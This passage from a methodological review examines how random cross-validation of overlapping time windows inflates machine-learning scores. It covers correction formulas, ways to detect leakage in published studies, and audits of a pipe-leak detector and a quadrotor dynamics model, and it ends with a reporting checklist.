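Blocked folds gave the most accurate error estimates, or tied for the most accurate, in every row. They were not noticeably pessimistic. Their median bias across all the wells was at most 0.01 metres, and they tended to be too optimistic for the wells with the largest true errors. Only the single test at the end leaned towards pessimism, by a median of 0.04 metres for the convolutional network and 0.02 metres for the LSTM.

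Doll and colleagues used each validation block to decide when to stop training, and then measured the error on the same block. This makes the measured error slightly too low, which may have hidden some of the pessimism caused by training on less data. They also did not test random folds, so the study can't show whether those would have been too optimistic.

Cerqueira and colleagues found repeated forward tests best for non-stationary series, while Doll and colleagues found blocked folds as good or better. One possible reason is that the forward tests in the groundwater study trained on 60% of the available data and the blocked folds on 80%. Another is that the series in the two studies changed in different ways. At one non-stationary well, the groundwater level peaked in the mid-1990s, fell until 2008 and then rose again. The blocked folds covered both high and low periods, and their estimate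 was off by 0.03 metres. The single test fell in the second high period, and its estimate was off by 0.19 metres. A series with a steady trend would not return to earlier levels, so its most recent stretch would be the best guide to the future.

Two other recent works do not answer the question. In *Confronting data leakage in environmental model optimisation*, Vervoort, Kapoor and colleagues announce a comparison of splits for river runoff and soil moisture, but their one-page abstract gives no results. In *Temporal cross-validation impacts multivariate time series subsequence anomaly detection evaluation*, Hespeler, Moriano and colleagues (2025) compared two forward schemes for detecting faults in vehicle networks. The sliding-window scheme gave higher and steadier scores than the walk-forward one, but there was no true error to compare them with, so the higher scores could be either more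 accurate or more inflated.

### Keeping the folds and correcting the score

Instead of discarding data, an analyst can keep the random folds and correct the score, as Rabinowicz and Rosset do for models whose predictions are weighted sums of the training answers. With the weights w(i,j) defined earlier, their corrected estimate is

CV + (2/n) Σ w(i,j)·Cov[y(i), y(j)] − 2 Σ w(new,j)·Cov[y(new), y(j)].

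CV is the ordinary cross-validated squared error. The first sum, over all pairs i and j, adds back the reduction in error that held-out points got from their correlation with the training data. The second sum subtracts the reduction that a new point will also get in the intended use. If the new point is as strongly correlated with the training data as the held-out points were, the two sums cancel and the ordinary score is correct.

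In the pure-noise example, the nearest-neighbour model gives the adjacent reading a weight of 1, and its cross-validated error is 0.2σ². The correction's first sum adds 2 × 0.9σ², which brings the total to 2σ², exactly the error on a fresh recording. For a prediction six steps after the end of the same recording, the second sum subtracts 2 × 0.9⁶σ², or 1.06σ². That leaves 0.94σ², an R² of 0.06, as before.

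The formula requires the weights, the covariances among the existing answers, and the covariances between those answers and the future one. In Rabinowicz and Rosset's simulations, estimating the covariances from the data reduced precision only slightly. It raised the standard deviation of the corrected estimate from 14.4 to 16.0 with 300 observations, and from 11.3 to 11.9 with 500. But they fitted a model with the same structure as the one that generated the data. If the analyst in the pure-noise example wrongly took φ to be 0.8, the corrected R² would be −0.8 instead of −1. If the analyst missed the correlation entirely, the correction would leave the estimate unchanged.

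Atanasov and colleagues avoid folds altogether. They start from generalized cross-validation, an old shortcut that estimates the error on new data by scaling up the error on the training data. For ridge regression on T independent data points, it is

error on new data ≈ training error / (1 − d)².

Here d is the effective number of coefficients per data point, which the analyst can calculate from the features and the penalty. When the data points are correlated, the formula changes. Let K be the matrix of correlations between data points, with eigenvalues k(1) to k(T), and find the number u for which

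d = (1/T) Σ k(t)/(k(t) + u).

Let d₂ be the same average with each term squared. The corrected estimate, which they call CorrGCV, then simplifies to

error on new data ≈ training error / [u(d − d₂)].

With independent data, all the eigenvalues are 1 and the formula reduces to the old one. As an extreme case of correlation, suppose every data point appears five times and d is 0.1. The old formula multiplies the training error by 1.23. In the new one, u is 5 and d₂ is 0.05, so the multiplier is 4. This is correct because only a fifth of the data points are distinct, which leaves half a coefficient per distinct point, and the old formula also gives 4 when applied to the distinct points alone.

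CorrGCV requires even more knowledge than Rabinowicz and Rosset's correction. The features and the noise must have the same pattern of correlation over time. If their patterns differ, the training data can't be used to correct the score without also knowing how strong the noise is. The theory also assumes Gaussian data and becomes exact only when there are many features and many data points. Atanasov and colleagues suggest estimating the autocorrelation at each lag and fitting a simple curve, such as an exponential, to the estimates. In their simulations, CorrGCV matched the true error when these conditions held. They conclude that earlier corrections, including the one in *Generalized Correlated Cross-Validation (GCCV)* (2011), do not become exact in this setting even with unlimited data.

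Both corrections use all the data and are a good choice for linear models of a series whose correlation is well understood. They do not cover neural networks or random forests that classify windows. For those, holding out blocks, recordings or people is still more dependable because it does not require a model of the correlation.

### When each class has only one stretch

No split or correction works if each class appears in only one stretch of time, as with the EEG image blocks. Suppose someone walks from 10:00 to 10:10 and sits from 10:10 to 10:20. Holding out all the walking leaves the model no examples of walking to train on, and holding out part of it means the model trains on walking from the same ten minutes it is tested on. Leaving a gap between the training and test data removes short-lived correlation, but not the effect of a state that lasts for the whole stretch.

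Write the average signal in each stretch as the effect of the activity plus the effect of the stretch. The difference between the two averages is

(walking − sitting) + (first stretch − second stretch).

The data give only the total, and more windows make it more precise but can't divide it into its two parts. Analytical corrections also fail, because they require an estimate of how much stretches vary when the activity stays the same, and there is only one stretch of each activity. As with the EEG recordings, testing on other people helps only if they did the activities in a different order.

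With two stretches per activity, an analyst can train on one of each and test on the others, but the order of the stretches still affects the score. If the order is walk, walk, sit, sit and the analyst holds out the middle two, a model that uses only the time and copies the label of the nearest training stretch gets both right. If the order is walk, sit, sit, walk, the same model never does better than chance, whichever stretch of each activity the analyst holds out.

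## How leakage is found in published evaluations

A reader can tell from a paper's text alone whether a leak was possible, but not how large it was. Measuring it requires the data or the code, and the most convincing check is to score the model on a new recording.

### What the text can reveal

Five questions cover most of what a reader needs to know:

- Did the researchers cut the recordings into windows before or after they divided the data?
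- How long were the windows, and how far apart did they start?
- What did the researchers assign to folds: windows, trials, recordings or people?
- How many windows came from each trial?
- Did the classes alternate over time, or did each occupy one or two long stretches?

Readers can sometimes work out from a paper's numbers how the data were windowed and split, even when the text doesn't say. If a paper describes an hour of continuous recording and 3,599 two-second windows, the windows must start about one second apart, so consecutive windows overlap by half. A confusion matrix, which counts test windows by true and predicted class, can show whether the data were split by window or by person. If each person contributed a different number of windows but the test set contains exactly 20% of the windows in every class, the researchers almost certainly split by window, because assigning whole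 people to the test set would rarely produce such exact proportions.

The name of a validation method often doesn't show whether the data were shuffled. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, train_test_split shuffles the data by default, but KFold does not. "Ten-fold cross-validation" can therefore mean that each fold contains windows scattered across the data or a single unbroken stretch.

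Some faults that are easy to spot have little effect on scores. Tello and colleagues criticise one activity-recognition study for apparently standardising its features on the whole data set before splitting it. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth measured nine versions of this kind of mistake on ordinary tabular data, and none raised AUC by more than 0.005. Picking the best of several models by their test scores raised it by 0.040. The effects may differ for windowed recordings, but a reader with limited time should check the split first.

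### How often papers give enough detail

*Reproducible machine learning research in mental workload classification using EEG* (Demirezen, Taşkaya Temizel and Brouwer, 2024) examined 59 papers and found that 93% named their cross-validation method. Of the papers that named one, 25% gave details of the split, which is about 14 papers, or 23% of all 59. Schroeder and colleagues cite this review but present the 25% as a share of all the studies.

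Even the corrected figure doesn't show how many papers give readers enough information to judge the split. Demirezen and colleagues counted a paper as giving details if it stated percentages, numbers of folds or a split by session. A paper that reports "five folds" might therefore count without showing how the data were assigned to them, while one that names leave-one-subject-out cross-validation identifies the unit of the split even if it gives no other parameters.

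The same papers described their recordings better than their splits. Of the 59, 93% gave the number of runs and sessions, and 86% gave the recording length or enough information to calculate it. About 80% cut the signal into segments, and nearly all of those gave the settings. A reader can therefore often work out the number of windows per trial. Only 68% gave the timing of all stimuli or events, which shows how the classes were spread over time. Only three papers shared their modelling code, so a reader who could not identify the split from the text usually could not find it in the code either.

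Tello and colleagues list 18 activity-recognition papers from 2017 to 2023 that combined sliding windows with random splits. They searched for examples of this fault and did not count papers without it, so the list shows that the practice persisted but not how common it was. The closest figure to a rate comes from an earlier review by Saeb and colleagues, in which 28 of 62 papers split their data by record.

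The evidence for the 18 cases varies. Two papers had public code that confirmed the random split, and Gupta's code explicitly turned shuffling on. In other cases, the paper's text was enough to identify the leakage. A study of electrical signals from a carpet sensor used three-second windows that started every 0.02 seconds, so consecutive windows shared over 99% of their samples, and then split the windows at random. A smart-home study shuffled windows in pairs to preserve their order, but neighbouring pairs could still end up on opposite sides of the split.

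Some of the other cases are less certain. Tello and colleagues inferred that one paper used a random split because its split ratio was 7:1:2 and its scores were similar to those of other papers on the list. A high score is weak evidence of a leak, because a better model would also score high. Another paper used stratified k-fold, which keeps the class proportions similar in each fold but does not necessarily shuffle. Without shuffling, overlap would affect far fewer test windows.

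At least five of the 18 papers also reported scores on people absent from training, so readers could see a gap between the two scores. In a study that detected eating from a sensor on the temple, accuracy fell from 94.4% with random folds to 89% on new people, even though the windows did not overlap.

The industrial-control review *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* scored 18 studies on how well they covered data partitioning and window overlap. Seven covered partitioning fully, eight partly and three not at all. For window overlap, the counts were three, six and nine. The abstract states that fewer than half of the studies apply disciplined partitioning, but 16 of the 18 are themselves surveys or reviews. The review describes random splits of correlated records as a recurring weakness, but its scores don't show how many experiments used them.

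The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compiled the best-known catalogue of leakage. Their 2023 survey identified 294 affected papers in 17 scientific fields, and by mid-2024 their running list had reached 648 papers in 30 fields, according to *Which Leakage Types Matter?*. The totals include every type of leakage, such as preprocessing on the full data set and features that reveal the answer. They don't show how many papers leaked through neighbouring windows, or what share of papers have leakage. Some of the growth could come from people searching more fields.

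### Tests that use the data or the code

The table lists the tests roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | Result that points to a leak |
|---|---|
| Predict the recording, trial or time from the features | Accuracy is well above chance |
| Change the overlap between windows | More overlap raises the random-fold score but not the score on held-out recordings or people |
| Score test windows by distance to the nearest training window | Error grows with distance |
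| Repeat the evaluation with coarser splits | The score falls once related windows stay together |
| Shuffle labels by trial | The random-fold score stays above chance |
| Make a fresh recording | The score falls on the new recording |

If a model can predict the time or trial from the features, they contain information that could cause a leak. A model trained on the actual task might not rely on that information, especially if the real signal is strong. Schroeder and colleagues describe several possible sources in EEG: electrodes shift, nervous participants relax, drowsiness changes the brain's rhythms, and tired eyes make people squint, which adds high-frequency muscle activity. Several slow changes together can identify a moment that none could identify alone. The test needs some windows from every trial in training, because a model cannot learn to identify a trial that is missing from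 its training data.

Changing the overlap also changes the number of training windows. In a study of logging crews, accuracy was highest, at about 89%, when windows overlapped by 90%. Tello and colleagues take this as a sign that overlap inflates scores, but extra training data could also explain it. To address this, Dehghani and colleagues repeated the comparison on new people. A score that doesn't change with overlap doesn't rule out a leak, since windows with no samples in common can still be correlated.

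Scoring test points by their distance from the nearest training point can show how quickly a leak fades. In the earlier pure-noise example with φ = 0.9, R² is 0.80 at one step, 0.62 at two and 0.46 at three. Random folds leave very few distant points to score; with five folds and 10,000 windows, only about 16 are more than two steps from any training window. The analyst therefore has to hold out long blocks and plot the error against distance from the block's edge. The error may also rise with distance because the process itself is changing. It can stay flat despite a leak if the leak affects the whole recording equally, such as one from a badly placed strap.

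### Finding the source with coarser splits

Coarser splits can show where a leak comes from as well as how large it is. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, gives an example from data without windows. An early model for predicting how soon programmers would remove a line of code reached an AUC of 0.92. Gurov did not believe this result and tried several ways of dividing the same kind of data. The table shows concordance, the share of pairs of lines that the model ranks in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5.

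| What the split keeps together | Concordance |
|---|---|
| Lines in the same file | 0.83 |
| Lines removed in the same event | 0.77 |
| Lines added in the same commit (a set of changes saved together) | 0.75 |
| Training on the past, testing on the future | 0.72 |

Gurov first suspected that the leakage came mainly from lines that were removed together. Keeping those lines on the same side of the split lowered the score only to 0.77, while keeping all lines from each commit together brought it close to the forward result. Lines from the same commit share context and often have the same outcome, and splitting by file had put them in both the training and test sets.

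A coarser split can also change what is measured. Splitting by repository gave the lowest score of all, but that score measures how well the model works on projects it has never seen. The forward score also varied with the test period, from 0.55 to 0.72 across five periods, and the 0.72 came from the same half-year as the other splits. Comparing the file split with the lowest-scoring period would have put the leak at 0.28 instead of 0.11.

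Coarser splits can also miss a leak if each class occupies a single stretch of time, as in the one-day recordings that Schroeder and colleagues used.

### Shuffled labels and fresh recordings

Shuffling labels by trial, as White and Power did, removes the real signal, so a score above chance is direct evidence that a model can use the trial structure. The score overstates how much leakage inflates accuracy when a model has a strong real signal to use instead. The test is also unreliable with very few trials. With two trials in each of two classes, only six label assignments are possible, and two of them leave the true grouping intact.

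Testing on a fresh recording comes closest to the intended use, but it can change much besides the train-test split. Platte and colleagues, for instance, used a different phone when they returned to their mine. A better test would use several new recordings made soon after the originals, in similar conditions and with the classes in a different order. Researchers seldom do this, and most audits, including the next two, hold out whole recordings from the existing data.

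### The pipeline audit

*Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims*, the November 2026 pipeline audit, re-examines a model reported to detect pipe leaks with 100% accuracy. The auditors belong to the same research programme as the original team and used the same equipment, a six-metre loop of pipe carrying air and water.

The experimenters ran the loop with no holes, one small hole, or two holes open, under 15 flow conditions that combined three gas speeds with five liquid speeds. They made one 30-second recording of each hole setting under each flow condition, using two pressure sensors that each took two readings a second. A recording has 61 readings per sensor. The auditors cut it into windows of ten readings with a step of one, which gives 52 windows, with consecutive windows overlapping by 90%.

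The original study trained on the first 80% of the data in time and tested on the last 20%, rather than using random folds. Every flow condition appeared in both parts, so the model had seen the earlier part of each test recording. If the study made this split after creating the windows, about nine of the ten or so test windows in each recording would also share readings with training windows.

The auditors instead held out all the recordings from one flow condition, trained on the other 14, and repeated this for every condition. The original model also took the gas and liquid speeds as inputs, so the auditors ran both splits with and without them. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

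| Test data | Speeds included | Speeds left out |
|---|---|---|
| Later part of familiar conditions | 93.3% | 88.4% |
| Unfamiliar flow condition | 62.6% | 59.1% |

Changing the split lowered accuracy by about 30 points whether or not the model was given the speeds. Leaving out the speeds lowered it by only three to five points. Under the strictest test, the model raised a false alarm on 34.1% of windows without a leak and missed 10.2% of windows with one. Both rates were originally close to zero.

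These results are strong evidence that the model would do badly at a new flow speed. They don't show how much of the 30-point drop comes from leakage between neighbouring windows, because each condition has only one recording of each class. Within a familiar condition, the model could score well by recognising the recording or by learning how a leak affects the pressure at that speed. Holding out the condition removes both advantages. A second set of recordings under the same 15 conditions would separate the two effects.

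The new conditions seem to have been difficult in their own right. Accuracy was exactly 33.3% in two conditions at the highest liquid speed, as it would be if the model put every window in the same class. Pressure in the pipe rises with flow speed, and the model relied most on the maximum downstream pressure, so these recordings may have fallen outside the range of its training data.

The auditors sometimes overstate their case. They compare the original 100% with 50.9% on the nine conditions used in the original study, and say the only change is whether the model saw the test condition in training. But they had also removed the speeds from the inputs. When they ran the original type of split themselves, on all 15 conditions, they got 93.3%. The drop of about 30 points in the table is a fairer estimate of the split's effect.

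They also say the drop persisted across all classifiers. They tested nine on unfamiliar conditions, where accuracy ranged from 39.4% to 61.6%, but give a score on familiar conditions for only one.

The 59.1% has a standard deviation of 0.6 points across ten retrainings with different random seeds. This understates the uncertainty for new conditions because it leaves out differences between conditions. The auditors also had to infer the labels for one sensor in six of the 15 conditions. They tuned their own model on a random split of windows, so neighbouring windows from the same recording could fall on both sides. They acknowledge this and found that tuning changed accuracy by only 2.3 points.

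A second data set, of 684 sound segments from a gas pipeline, did involve a random split. The task was to identify one of three pressure levels. Accuracy was 96.8% with the random split and 35.4% when the auditors held out one combination of microphone position and background noise. When they also removed the inputs that identified this combination, held-out accuracy was 33.7%, almost exactly chance. The 61-point drop again measures more than leakage, because there were only four combinations and a new microphone position is a real change in the task.

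In the audit's introduction, the auditors credit a wind-speed study with showing that bad cross-validation inflated performance by 20.5%, and they later call this an accuracy gap. If the figure comes from Albelali and Ahmed's temperature forecasts, which gave the same number, it is not a difference in accuracy and does not measure the effect of random folds.

### The quadrotor audit

Shulman's July 2026 audit isolates the leak better because it keeps the test data fixed and changes only the training data. It measures how much a model of drone flight seems to improve when its training set includes windows from the test flights.

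The recordings come from a public collection of flights by a 27-gram four-rotor drone. A neural network uses the drone's current state, including its position, speed and orientation, and its motor commands to predict how that state will change over the next hundredth of a second. To predict further ahead, the network uses its own predictions as inputs.

Shulman set aside 26 of the 106 usable flights for testing and chose 50 starting points in each. None of these flights was flown for the audit, and the training data could include other repetitions of the same manoeuvres. Shulman then built two training sets of 16,000 windows each. The clean set came entirely from other flights. For the contaminated set, Shulman replaced 4,000 of these windows with 4,000 from the test flights. In both cases, Shulman used windows from eight further flights to decide when to stop training.

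Shulman trained 20 pairs of networks, each pair with a different random seed. The main measure was the position error after one second. Errors above two metres counted as two metres, so that failures stayed in the average.

| Time ahead | Error, clean training | Error, contaminated training | Reduction | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.117 m | 0.096 m | 17.8% | −0.031 to −0.011 m |
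| 1 s | 0.299 m | 0.262 m | 12.1% | −0.074 to +0.001 m |
| 2 s | 0.739 m | 0.662 m | 10.4% | −0.139 to −0.016 m |

Before running the experiment, Shulman decided to count the leak as confirmed only if the one-second error fell by at least 10% and the interval was entirely below zero. The interval just crosses zero, so Shulman reports a negative result. The other two intervals exclude zero, as do all three for a second network, which received the drone's position relative to its target. That network's error fell by about 16% to 17%. A leak of some size therefore seems likely despite the negative result.

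Almost all the uncertainty came from differences between flights, so testing on more flights would have narrowed the interval much more than training more networks. In one flight, designed to excite the drone at many frequencies, contamination lowered the error by 0.376 metres, which accounts for about two fifths of the average difference. In the 12 flights that traced a three-leaf pattern, contamination made almost no difference on average.

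Shulman calls the contamination a deliberately strong test, since 90.5% of the added windows lay inside a two-second stretch used for testing. An ordinary random split might leak even more, because it would usually put the reading a hundredth of a second before or after each test reading into training. But this network predicts the drone's next state from its current one, and the same physics applies to every flight. The task therefore resembles forecasting a series from its own past, so from Bergmeir's result we would expect less leakage than in classifying windows that share a label.

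An audit can easily have the same kinds of fault as the work it examines. An earlier version of the experiment showed a larger gap. Independent review then found that its two training sets differed in size and that data from the test flights could affect when training stopped. The error also excluded failed predictions.

### What a paper should report

The following items would let a reader judge most splits of windowed recordings. They draw on recommendations from both audits and from Schroeder and colleagues.

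1. The intended use, such as predicting later in the same recording or working on a new person.
2. The number of people, recordings and trials, the length of each trial, and the order of the classes in time.
3. The window length, the step, and the number of windows per trial.
4. Whether the researchers cut the windows before or after the split.
5. The unit they assigned to folds, whether they shuffled it, the number of folds, and the length of any gap.
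6. The data they used for scaling, choosing features, tuning and stopping training, and whether those steps kept the same units apart.
7. Any input that identifies the person, trial or operating condition, whether it would be available in use, and the score without it.
8. The score for each held-out person, recording or condition, with an interval that reflects variation between them as well as between training runs.
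9. The code, and a file showing which windows were in each fold.

The description of the split can be short. For example, "Thirty people each did six one-minute trials of every activity, in random order. We divided the people into ten folds, then cut each trial into 23 non-overlapping 2.56-second windows."
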